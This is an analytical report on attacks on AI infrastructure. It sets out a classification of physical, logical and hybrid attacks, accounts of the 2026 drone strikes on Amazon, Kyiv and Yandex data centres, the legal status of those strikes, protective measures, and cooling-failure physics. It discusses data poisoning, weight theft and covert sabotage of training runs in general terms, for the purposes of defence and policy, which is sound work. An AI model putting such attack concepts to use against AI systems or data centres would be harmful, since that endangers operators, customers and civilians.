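# Physical, logical and hybrid attacks on AI infrastructure

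## What AI infrastructure consists of and how attacks on it are classified

AI infrastructure is the sites, power supplies, cooling equipment, chips, networks, data and stored models needed to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it is in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, but some is in power stations, waterworks, chip factories and the laptops of the engineers who write the training software. An attack on AI infrastructure is an attempt to destroy, disable, corrupt or steal any part of it. The attacker may be a state, a criminal group, a protester or an employee.

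AI sites share most of their weak points with factories, power grids and ordinary data centres, which engineers have studied for decades. The newer weak points are that so much scarce hardware is concentrated in a few buildings and that its product is a file, which a thief can copy remotely. Armed forces have begun to treat the sites as targets. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on protecting US data centres by the think tank American Security Project, describes the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 on Amazon facilities in the Gulf as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI.

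### From raw data to daily use

To build a model, developers first collect text, images or other material, clean it, label some of it and convert it into a form that a training program can read. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists high-capacity storage as the main equipment for this stage, either a file system spread over many machines or space in a commercial cloud. Smith and Ingram consider the stage especially vulnerable to tampering because developers rely on outside data sources, third-party software and human annotators.

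The next stage is the training run, the long computation that produces a model from the data. The program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjusts the model weights to reduce the error. It then repeats this with another batch. The weights are a very large set of numbers that contain everything the model has learned.

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips, usually GPUs (graphics processing units), that perform many calculations in parallel. No single chip is fast enough for a large model, so engineers link thousands into a cluster. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, which makes the network between them as necessary as the chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, explained in 2024 that GPUs in a training cluster generally need to be close together to communicate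 quickly.

Training takes weeks or months. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) calculates a median training time of 1,572 hours, a little over nine weeks, for notable models of 2025, though only 13 of those models had usable data. Components fail during runs this long, and SemiAnalysis singles out networking components for their high failure rates. The training program therefore periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which the run can restart. After an ordinary failure, the developers lose the work done since the last good checkpoint and the time needed to repair the fault and reload.

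The local electricity company can see power consumption drop when tens of thousands of GPUs wait together for a checkpoint to save. SemiAnalysis estimates that these swings reach tens of megawatts almost instantly.

When the training run ends, the weights are the finished model. They are stored as files, and whoever holds them can run the model on suitable hardware. For daily use, called inference, operators load the weights into the memory of accelerators, and the model answers requests. Sometimes they first compress the weights, for example from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, so that the model fits on smaller machines. Smith and Ingram count this conversion as another point at which somebody could tamper. Demand for inference varies with user activity, and Clancy and Naugle assume that inference hardware runs at 40% of capacity, compared with 80% for training. Operators can run copies of one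 model at several sites, so losing a site reduces capacity, whereas a training run stops if it loses its cluster.

AI infrastructure also depends on machinery that isn't specific to AI. Data centres draw power from the local grid and keep uninterruptible power supplies and large generators for blackouts. Pumps and chillers remove the heat. The computers that run such industrial equipment are called control systems, or operational technology. The American Security Project lists data centre control systems for cooling, fire suppression, door access, water pumps and power distribution. These systems matter here because someone who gains access to one over a network can operate heavy machinery.

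### Power and rack density

The November edition of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing hardware. The next two sites have about 946 and 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects the largest site now under construction to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

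Epoch estimates these capacities from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The leading site's capacity could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. The estimate for that site also excludes cooling, for which Epoch usually adds a fifth at peak for Amazon sites. That would bring the total to roughly 1,240 MW. Operators often divide a data centre among many jobs and customers, so a site's full capacity may not go to a single training run.

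Figures in this field go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Clancy and Naugle, who published in June 2026, used an older edition of Epoch's data that lists the Amazon site at 751 MW.

Some numbers are wrong. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars write that training can use clusters of over 100,000 GPUs, "requiring 150,000 megawatts", or 1.5 MW per chip. SemiAnalysis gives a figure of more than 150 MW for a cluster of the same size, or about 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Its figure for the 24,000 chips on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model is 30 MW, or 1.25 kW per chip. The article's number is therefore about a thousand times too high, most likely because someone wrote megawatts instead of kilowatts. It is also more than the 100,000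 MW that Vogt and Kollars expect data centres worldwide to add by 2030.

Newer chips draw more power. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, allots 5 MW to 1,152 GPUs in Nvidia's current system. That is about 4.3 kW per GPU, including its share of the power for any other equipment the 5 MW supplies, so 100,000 GPUs would need about 430 MW. However, Nvidia claims that the system can train a model with a quarter of the GPUs that the previous generation needed.

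A rack is a cabinet of servers nearly seven feet tall. Its power draw, called rack density, determines how the operator has to cool the building. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators for the most typical rack density at their sites. The average passed 11 kW for the first time, but without a handful of very dense new sites it was 7.8 kW. The most common answer has been 4 to 5 kW for over a decade. Only 24% of operators had any racks at 30 kW or above.

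Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kW per Vera Rubin rack, around fifty times the most common rack density. Clancy and Naugle give a range of 30 to 250 kW for AI racks and say those above 100 kW require liquid cooling. According to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*, Nvidia describes Vera Rubin as its first fully liquid-cooled system. An operator can't install such racks in an older building without rebuilding much of it.

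Two of Clancy and Naugle's derived figures need care. They calculate a cabinet's power by multiplying rack power by four, because they take a cabinet to hold four racks. Their example cabinet holds 32 H100 chips, an earlier Nvidia model, and draws about 48 kW at 1.5 kW a chip, but their method gives at least 120 kW. Their water estimates lack a unit of time, but the inputs show that they are in litres per hour. Their figure of 458,000 litres for the Amazon site would be about 11 million litres a day at full load.

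### Physical, logical and hybrid attacks

There is no standard way to classify attacks on all this equipment. The division into physical, logical and hybrid attacks is a working one, and other writers classify them differently.

A physical attack damages or disables sites, equipment, power or cooling, for example through a drone strike or a fire in a substation. A logical attack corrupts or steals data, code or model weights, and can leave the site undamaged. Logical attacks include data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, and exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of files out of a protected system. Smith and Ingram observe that AI gives intruders inside a network new aims besides taking files, such as slowing a system down, making it less accurate or flooding its users with false alarms.

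A hybrid attack combines physical and logical means, or disguises its cause or author so that investigators struggle to establish what happened. An attack can do one without the other. An intruder who wrecks a pump over a network and soon claims responsibility combines both means without disguising the attack. An employee who spoils a training run using only code could still disguise the cause, leaving colleagues to look for a faulty chip. In both cases, the visible damage does not reliably show what kind of attack caused it.

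*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and arranges attacks as steps of escalation. The lowest step is espionage. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, or hackers quietly degrade a training run. The third is overt cyberattacks, for example on chip cooling or a nearby power plant. The fourth is kinetic attacks, meaning strikes with weapons on the data centre or its power supply. Beyond these four steps, the paper allows for "broader hostilities", in which states threaten things unrelated to AI.

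This ladder ranks acts by how provocative they are, so it tracks visibility fairly well but is less useful for identifying what has broken. Covert sabotage includes both altering training data, which is a logical attack, and cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often, which damage hardware. The example ladder puts weight theft on the same step, although theft leaves the victim's model working as before. Only the kinetic step closely matches a single category, physical attack.

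### The Maryland and Sandia model

Timothy Clancy, of the University of Maryland, and Asmeret Naugle, of Sandia National Laboratories, examine what a country needs in order to have AI under its own control, which they call AI sovereignty, and how a rival could take it away. They use a causal loop diagram, a map of which quantities raise or lower others. The smallest unit in the diagram is the server cabinet, with its chips, electricity and water. Cabinets make up data centres, and the
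total computing capacity of a country's data centres is the diagram's main measure of its power in AI.

The central mechanism is a loop of growth and underinvestment. Growing demand for AI creates a shortage of some input, such as water. The shortage prompts investment, which adds supply after a delay. If enough supply arrives, growth resumes and creates the next shortage; if not, demand falls. The delays differ between inputs, so a country with plenty of accelerators can still stall because it lacks the electricity to run them. Clancy and Naugle then add a rival country. One country tries to increase its inputs (accelerators, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers), while the other tries to reduce them. An attack on any of these inputs can slow AI growth overall, including an attack on a waterworks whose owner has never thought of it as AI infrastructure.

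A rival can act on the levers through "direct kinetic actions", such as the Iranian drone strikes, or "indirect non-kinetic effects", which cover cyber operations, space, information, economic coercion and diplomacy. The indirect group is much wider than logical attack. It includes an intrusion into a chiller, but also a campaign that stirs up local anger about a new power line, and a trade embargo, which few people would call an attack on infrastructure. However, the model omits poisoned training data and compromised chip supply chains, which Clancy and Naugle leave for later versions, even though data sets are among its levers. Theft of weights also fits the model poorly because it doesn't reduce the victim's computing capacity.

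The model therefore explains well why power and water count as AI targets, but it covers logical attacks in little detail. Its loops also have no numbers. Clancy and Naugle call the model preliminary and plan to build a simulation. Until they do, nobody can use the diagram to tell which intervention matters most.

### Where the division blurs

Suppose an intruder enters a data centre's control system over a network and stops the cooling. The intruder touches only software, but the pumps stop and chips overheat or shut down. Hendrycks and colleagues would class this as an overt cyberattack, and Clancy and Naugle would put it under indirect effects. The American Security Project, whose headings are physical, cyber and kinetic, would call it cyber. Smith and Ingram sort threats by the component at risk (models, data, software, run-time environment, hardware) and have no heading for cooling.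 In the working classification it is a hybrid attack, because it uses logical means to cause a physical effect, whether or not the intruder tries to hide.

An attacker can also use physical access to carry out a logical attack, as when an employee walks into a server room and copies a model's weights onto a drive. The American Security Project would count this as a physical attack, because its definition includes theft and espionage by anyone who exploits access to people, property or equipment. This report classifies it as logical, because the loss is a file and the equipment is unharmed. A cooling controller that somebody altered at the factory is even harder to classify, because it is a piece of hardware but the alteration may be a few lines of code.

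Reports can also be unclear about whether an attack did physical or logical damage. In 2024, hackers with links to Ukraine's security service claimed to have "virtually destroyed" a data centre that Russian companies used. That phrase alone does not make clear whether they wiped disks or ruined machines.

So a single label leaves out information that an investigator needs. The table lists the means of entry, the damage, the visibility of the cause and the category for each main kind of case.

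| Case | Means of entry | Damage | Visibility of the cause | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strike on a data centre | Weapon from outside | Building, power, cooling, chips | High; wreckage remains | Physical |
| Network intrusion that stops the cooling | Control system | Cooling, then computing | Mixed; the stoppage is obvious, the intrusion may not be | Hybrid |
| Poisoned training data | Material that developers collect | Behaviour of the model | Low, perhaps until long after training | Logical |
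| Theft of model weights | Network access or an insider | Secrecy; the original still works | Low unless records show the transfer | Logical |
| Sabotage of a training run that resembles a fault | Insider or intruder in the cluster | Time and results of the run | Low; ordinary failures look similar | Hybrid |
| Attack with false evidence of its author | Any | Any | Damage plain, author in doubt | Hybrid |

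## The 2026 drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, Russia attacked a series of commercial data centres in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine attacked three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in October. The Yandex strikes are the most directly relevant to AI, because the company trained its models on three supercomputers at those sites. The earlier strikes show more about how customers lose service and data, because Amazon and the Kyiv hosting company MiroHost described the outcome in some detail.

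### The Amazon sites in the Gulf

At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its leader. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones, which carry explosives into their target, struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning.

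Accounts of the Bahrain damage differ. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts all three buildings as deliberate targets. According to an article on a Georgia Tech website, it is less clear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site. Amazon's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), refers to a drone strike "in close proximity to one of our facilities". Amazon's account, which points to a near miss, is the best evidence because the company had access to the building.

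Later attacks on Bahrain leave less doubt. Cruise missiles struck the site months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, and Iranian state media claimed that it had been "destroyed". By early August the American and Iranian sides had hit at least five data centres in the region, including one belonging to a bank in Tehran, according to CNN as cited in the Chinese news report *美伊战事新变化* (凤凰网, 2026).

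UNIDIR calls the March strikes the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The qualifier "commercial" is needed because a Russian missile had already destroyed a government backup data centre in Kyiv in February 2022, according to *«Скорбная Data»*, a chronology by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI.

Amazon said the strikes damaged the structure of the buildings and disrupted power to the equipment inside, and that efforts to put out fires caused water damage in some places. Servers that have only lost power may work again once electricity returns, but water can ruin equipment that the explosion never reached. Nearly 60 AWS services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*, and the outages affected some banks.

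Amazon designs its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into availability zones, each a cluster of one or more data centres, so customers can keep copies of their systems in more than one. The Bahrain region lost one zone in March, and Amazon began advising customers to move elsewhere, which most did. In April, disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline. A customer with copies in both of those zones but none outside Bahrain could therefore still lose them all.

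On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore access to data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE region's three zones. It wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in an update that Reuters obtained and The Times of Israel carried in *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Amazon had assessed all the affected infrastructure and exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved in time. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Headlines about lost data in "Bahrain and the UAE" are therefore accurate for the whole Bahrain region but for only one zone of the UAE region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) makes the same distinction.

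Jarnecki and Sylvia consider it highly likely that Iran aimed at the two UAE buildings. Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely, and a data centre is a large target. An Iranian news agency also listed American technology companies as "legitimate targets", but it did so after the strikes, so the list is weaker evidence of what Iran intended on 1 March.

They suggest that Iran wanted to impose economic costs on the Gulf states, to affect or learn about its enemies' military computing, and to disrupt ordinary life. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent, likewise describes a strategy of countering military might with economic pain. The military motive is the hardest to support, because Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these particular buildings.

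The economic motive better fits what followed. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI complex, about five times the capacity of the largest AI data centre now operating, and expected OpenAI to take a fifth of it. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI had signed no lease more than a year after the announcement. The strikes may not be the only reason for the lack of a lease, but they led the UAE to revise its plans, and it is now considering dispersed or underground buildings.

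### The strikes on Kyiv

Russia began systematic attacks on Ukraine's commercial data centres in mid-September. The first strikes caused few serious failures. Cloud companies renting space at a site belonging to the operator BeMobile had temporary outages and moved most services to backup sites.

The strikes of 23 September did more harm. About 100,000 households in Kyiv had trouble with their internet connections, according to Ukrainian digital ministry figures cited by RTVI. Two days later Russian forces twice struck a data centre belonging to Cosmonova. The second strike shut it down completely, and the company announced that it would not reopen. A drone strike on a data centre in Kyiv's business district killed four people in the area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

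Counts of the damage vary with their starting date. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reports that at least eight companies have had data centres damaged or destroyed since 23 September. Aaj Tak's *एक-दूसरे का डेटा सेंटर उड़ा रहे रूस और यूक्रेन*, an Indian report that counts from mid-September, gives a figure of 14 operators in 12 days.

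An attack on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web hosting company and domain registrar (RTVI lists it under 24 September). MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told *Scientific American* that he drove to the site and saw a column of black smoke. The staff were in a shelter elsewhere. The attack affected only about one in 20 of the company's customers.

The company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to take over from its Ukrainian equipment, which Olshansky said had effectively doubled its available capacity. A second set of machines is a large expense for a hosting company, and it worked because websites do not have to be hosted in a particular building. The figure of one in 20 also comes from the company, and it counts customers without measuring how much each affected customer lost.

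A ballistic missile destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the telecommunications company Datagroup on the night of 18–19 October. Datagroup judged the equipment beyond repair but kept its services running from backup sites.

### The strikes on Yandex

Yandex provides search, email, maps, taxis, payments and cloud computing across Russia. On the night of 7–8 October, Ukrainian drones started a fire at its data centre in Sasovo, and the site shut down completely. The next night, drones hit its largest data centre, in Kaluga, and knocked out several modules. On the night of 10–11 October, they hit a third data centre, in Vladimir, which also shut down. The Kaluga site has a capacity of about 63 megawatts, according to Aaj Tak, roughly a sixteenth of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

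It was at first unclear whether Ukraine meant to hit Yandex. The Sasovo data centre occupies former premises of a machine-tool plant that is under Western sanctions, and Meduza reported after the first strike that either could have been the target. The attacks on two more Yandex sites within three days make an accident unlikely. President Zelensky also said that Ukraine would answer Russia's attacks on data centres in kind. *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026), an Armenian article from mitk.am, cites an anonymous senior official familiar with the operation, who likewise said Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that Ukraine could do the same to them.

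The outages reached well beyond Yandex's own customers. Taxi drivers and couriers could not withdraw their earnings, and the federal systems for veterinary oversight and pesticide tracing went into emergency mode. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) found disruption in at least six countries. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. Yandex arranged for three rival providers to take over affected customers' services more quickly. An industry source told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive.

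#### The three supercomputers

Sasovo housed two of Yandex's supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. The third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. Yandex uses them to train neural networks. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* gives their peak speeds as 29.42, 20.03 and 20.64 petaflops respectively (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). These add up to about 70 petaflops, whereas The Insider gives a combined 50.36, which is probably the speed the machines reached in a benchmark test rather than their theoretical peak.

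Chervonenkis is Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer. It ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since fallen out of the top hundred. It uses Nvidia A100s, older chips that sanctions make hard for a Russian company to replace. The strikes therefore threatened much of Russia's known capacity for training AI, but only a small share of the world's.

The most detailed case that the machines were badly damaged comes from T-invariant, an independent Russian science publication. Its article appears in English as Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Four computing specialists told T-invariant they were convinced the damage was serious. They start with the cooling system, in which fans draw outside air through filters and past the servers. During a fire, those fans could pull in soot even if the flames never reached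 the server room.

Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity. Its particles can bridge the narrow gaps between the metal tracks on a circuit board, cause short circuits and burn out the board. Other products of combustion can corrode the metal. By the article's estimate, cleaning could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

The article acknowledges that much depends on the condition of the filters. Liquid cooling would also have reduced the danger. Yandex announced in the summer of 2026 that it was beginning to install liquid cooling, but the specialists doubted that it had finished at every site. They show how a nearby fire could wreck a supercomputer, but not that one did, because they reasoned from how such buildings work rather than from an inspection of the machines.

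The Insider was more cautious, writing on 12 October that it was still unclear whether the supercomputers had been damaged. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said in the article that mitk.am reprinted that nobody really knew how bad the damage was. He inferred that it was substantial because two of the data centres were still switched off.

On 26 October Yandex commented on the supercomputers for the first time, saying that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations. The company said they would continue to train language models and would rejoin its services "once brought back online" (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026), so they were evidently not yet running.

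This contradicts the specialists' conclusion. Only 18 days had passed since the first strike, too few for months of cleaning, so if Yandex is right, the soot was light or never got in. Yandex is better placed to know, because it can examine the machines and the specialists could not, but it also has customers and shareholders to reassure. Its shares had fallen by more than 3% after the first strike. "Unharmed" could also describe machines that needed some cleaning before the move. The best test would be a published benchmark from the reassembled computers, or a new model that Yandex could show it had trained on them.

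#### What Yandex recovered

Yandex says it recovered 97.16% of the customer data that the strikes affected and lost the other 2.84% because of damaged equipment and missing backups. Customers who had switched on its backup tools before the strikes lost nothing. TechRadar notes that the company has not disclosed how many customers were involved or how the loss was spread across the sites. The 2.84% could therefore be small amounts from many customers or all the data of a few.

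Ukraine continued the campaign after the Yandex strikes. On 14 October drones attacked a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in the Saratov region, and on 18 October they attacked one belonging to the social media company VK. About five Russian data centres were attacked that month, including the Yandex sites.

### Lost service, lost data and lost training capacity

The strikes caused three different kinds of loss, which need different remedies, though companies and journalists often describe the result in a single word, such as "outage" or "recovery".

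Lost service means people can't use a website, a payment system or an AI model for a time. The operator can restore it by running the same software on other machines. MiroHost did this as far as its reserve capacity abroad allowed, and Yandex reported a gradual return of search, maps and email on 10 October, between the second and third strikes.

In its coverage of the Gulf strikes, the Indian newspaper Mint distinguishes lost data from lost computing capacity. A business can reopen on new machines, but it can recover its old records only if another copy exists. Amazon's phrase "unable to restore access" is slightly weaker than saying that the strikes destroyed every disk, but the practical result is the same for a customer with no other copy.

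A developer that loses training capacity no longer has the hardware to produce new models. Backups of weights and checkpoints at another site preserve finished models and much of the progress of an interrupted run, but the developer needs another cluster of suitable size to continue the run. Mint notes that smaller data centres scattered around a country can take over some everyday processing but can't replace the large clusters on which developers train advanced models.

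The 97.16% figure therefore doesn't measure Yandex's ability to train AI. Almost all customer data could be safe even with all three supercomputers out of use, as appears to have been the case in late October. That loss of capacity is temporary if Yandex's statement is correct, but it will last until the company can find new chips if T-invariant's specialists are right.

Sberbank reported that its services were running normally after the strike, as one would expect because the building was unfinished. According to Aaj Tak, the site was due to house Russia's largest supercomputer from 2027, so damage there could delay future training without interrupting services or losing data. It is uncertain how long such delays might last, and this matters greatly to proposals for deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

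### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, permits attacks on military objectives and forbids attacks on civilian objects. According to UNIDIR, a data centre is a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying all or part of it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

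A data centre that the armed forces own and operate will usually meet these conditions, and one that handles only civilian work will not. Centres that fall between the two are harder to classify. Kubo Mačák, a specialist quoted by mitk.am, said there may be grounds for an attack if the attacker knows that a centre stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools.

An attack that meets both conditions must also be proportionate. Jarnecki and Sylvia say this means the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm. The treaty rule is somewhat more permissive, since it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Jarnecki and Sylvia argue that the harm can include outages, lost data and effects on other critical infrastructure, even if the strike injures nobody.

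Some commercial data centres can arguably be treated as military objectives because armed forces now run military systems in them. Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on the public cloud. AWS hosts Maven, which the United States uses to help identify targets. Disabling such a system may give an attacker as much military advantage as destroying a headquarters.

During the Spanish-American War, American forces attacked the lines of a British-owned telegraph company in Cuba because it carried military messages. The company later sued, and a tribunal sided with the United States. Mahmoud Abuwasel, a lawyer whom TechTarget interviewed, cites the case as a precedent for the data centre strikes.

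The objection is mainly that an attacker will struggle to show that a particular building was helping the enemy on a particular day. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's work runs, and they can move that work between buildings. This makes the telegraph precedent weaker than it looks, because a cable has a fixed route and its traffic is easier to connect to a place.

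The ability to move work also complicates the second condition, because destroying one building may seem to bring little advantage if a military system can resume in another country within minutes. UNIDIR holds that lawyers should assess the advantage without regard to such backups, so a military customer's spare copies abroad would not give the original building more legal protection. Taking backups into account would make the military systems with the best backups the hardest to target lawfully, but it would also fit the requirement that the advantage be definite.

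To justify its strikes, Iran has pointed to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, published by the Iranian news agency Mehr, accepts that the military importance of data centres does not make all of them lawful targets, and that each facility's actual role must be examined. It then concludes that Iran's strikes on centres supporting American operations were legitimate. That conclusion requires evidence that the data centres in the UAE supported those operations. UNIDIR found no public information on whether they did, and a contract with Israel does not show what the UAE facilities were used for.

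Russia's defence ministry similarly claimed that data centres in Kyiv processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that they were not military targets and that they carried life-saving warnings of missile and drone attacks. The same data centre could do both, in which case it might be a military objective, but the loss of the warnings would weigh heavily against an attack.

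The mitk.am article says the strikes on the Yandex sites were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. The official's remark about showing that two can play suggests retaliation, which satisfies neither condition. Training a commercial language model would satisfy the first condition only if the armed forces used the model or the computers. After the strikes in Russia, Jarnecki said that such attacks probably breach humanitarian law. This is compatible with Mačák's view, because Mačák describes what would make an attack lawful and Jarnecki doubts that these attacks met that standard.

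The law also requires defending states to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control. UNIDIR asks whether this could require them to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings. Separation would make it easier to tell which buildings are protected, but it would also make the military ones easier to identify.

UNIDIR leaves open whether data can itself be a military objective, which would let an attacker justify destroying a building to destroy the data stored there. It also leaves open when civilian technicians who maintain military systems lose their protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities. Because computing work can run anywhere, an army may depend on computers in a neutral country, which gives its enemy a reason to widen the war.

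### Protection against strikes

Most security standards for data centres concern intruders and call for fences, guards, cameras and backup power, none of which stops a drone. The buildings are also large, fixed in place and full of expensive equipment.

Operators can still reduce the damage from some attacks. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, told Stokel-Walker that operators can build screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and hang netting to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Protecting this equipment matters because damage to power or cooling can disable a site even if its servers are intact. *Kommersant* reports that some Russian operators are strengthening defences around their outdoor equipment and expect to pass the cost on to customers.

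Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn of approaching drones, but aviation law generally forbids private companies to jam them or shoot them down without official permission. Olshansky doubts that physical protection is workable in a war zone. He said that no fire suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone, and that putting a data centre deep underground is rarely realistic. The UAE is still considering building underground, because it has a large investment to protect and cannot move away from Iran.

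Dispersal has the best record in these cases, provided that one campaign of strikes cannot reach all the copies. Availability zones within Bahrain would have coped with a fire or a local power cut, but they were too close together for a war. MiroHost's reserves were in countries that Russia was not attacking. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, says that cloud providers already sell ways to spread work across distant regions, but that many customers decline because of the cost and technical complexity.

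National law can prevent companies from spreading their data across countries. Ukrainian providers have kept backups on servers in the European Union, but Russia's strict rules on storing data within the country limit that option for Russian companies. Governments often adopt such rules to keep control of their citizens' information. Jarnecki and Sylvia argue that the Gulf strikes weaken the case for storing all data domestically, but they also see a problem with relying on American companies abroad. If Iran treats those companies as targets, moving data to another of their cloud regions may not remove all of the risk.

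Backups are cheaper than duplicate computing capacity, and the Yandex figures show their value. After the strikes, Yandex made automatic backups the default for new virtual machines (the simulated computers that cloud customers rent), though customers can turn them off. It also opened an additional availability zone at a separate location. *Kommersant*'s sources reported growing interest in data centres in Kazakhstan, and two said some companies had already begun to move.

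These measures protect finished AI models better than they protect the clusters used to train them. Developers can keep a finished model safe from a strike by copying its weights to another country, though each extra copy could be stolen. A second training cluster costs far more than a copy of the weights, and developers can't easily spread one cluster over distant sites.

Governments can also designate data centres as critical infrastructure, a legal status for facilities on which a society depends. After the Gulf strikes, Jack Alexander of the security company Quorum Cyber called for this in TechTarget. The European Union, Britain and the United States already treat data centres as critical or essential infrastructure in some regulations, according to RUSI. Yet the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, considers the United States unprepared to defend them, according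 to Bisnow.

The designation therefore has little effect until a government decides who must provide the defence and who pays. Jarnecki and Sylvia add that most states don't know in detail which vital services depend on which cloud data centres, or where those data centres are. Without that information, a government with a limited number of air defence systems can't decide which data centres to protect with them.

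## What happens when an AI data centre loses its cooling

The drone strikes did much of their harm through fire, water and lost power. A cooling failure can also stop a data centre, even when the building is undamaged. Almost all the electricity the chips draw turns into heat, so without cooling they have to slow down or switch off. Operators have less time to react with a dense AI cluster than with ordinary servers. Most of the evidence about the consequences comes from accidents. Cooling has failed at several large sites since 2023, and some of the operators have explained why.

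### How heat leaves a chip

In an air-cooled server, heat passes from the chip into a heat sink, a finned block of metal. Fans blow air across the fins, and in many data centres the warm air then passes over pipes of chilled water. Other sites draw in outside air instead, which is why the fires at Yandex raised fears of soot in its supercomputers.

In a liquid-cooled server, the heat sink is replaced by a cold plate, a metal plate that sits against the chip and has narrow channels inside. Coolant, usually treated water or a mixture of water and propylene glycol, flows through the channels and picks up heat. Pumps move the warm coolant to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes through thin metal walls into a second loop of the building's own water. The two liquids never mix, which keeps dirt and minerals out of the narrow channels. The second loop carries the heat outside to chillers (large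 refrigeration machines), cooling towers (which evaporate some of the water) or radiators with fans.

The system also needs filters, leak detectors, the right coolant chemistry and computers to control it. Voice&Data's *Vertiv expands partnerships for AI data centre liquid cooling* (2026) points out that a problem in one part can affect the rest. Coolant can also escape. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center* (2026) reports that between 5,000 and 6,000 gallons of propylene glycol (roughly 19,000 to 23,000 litres) spilled from a SpaceXAI site in Mississippi in November 2026. The article does not mention an outage.

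Dense racks need liquid cooling because air carries so little heat. If the coolant warms by 10 °C as it passes through, a 227 kW Vera Rubin rack needs about 19 cubic metres of air every second, the volume of a small bedroom, or 5.4 litres of water. For the same temperature rise, an ordinary 7.8 kW rack needs only about 0.65 cubic metres of air a second, which fans can supply.

### How fast the water warms

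Suppose the chillers stop while the chips and pumps keep running. The heat has nowhere to go, so it builds up in the water. If 100 kW of chips heat 200 kg of water, the rate of warming is the power divided by the mass of the water and by its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree:

100,000 W ÷ (200 kg × 4,186 J/kg °C) ≈ 0.12 °C per second

The water therefore warms by 10 °C in about 84 seconds. At 227 kW, the same water would take 37 seconds.

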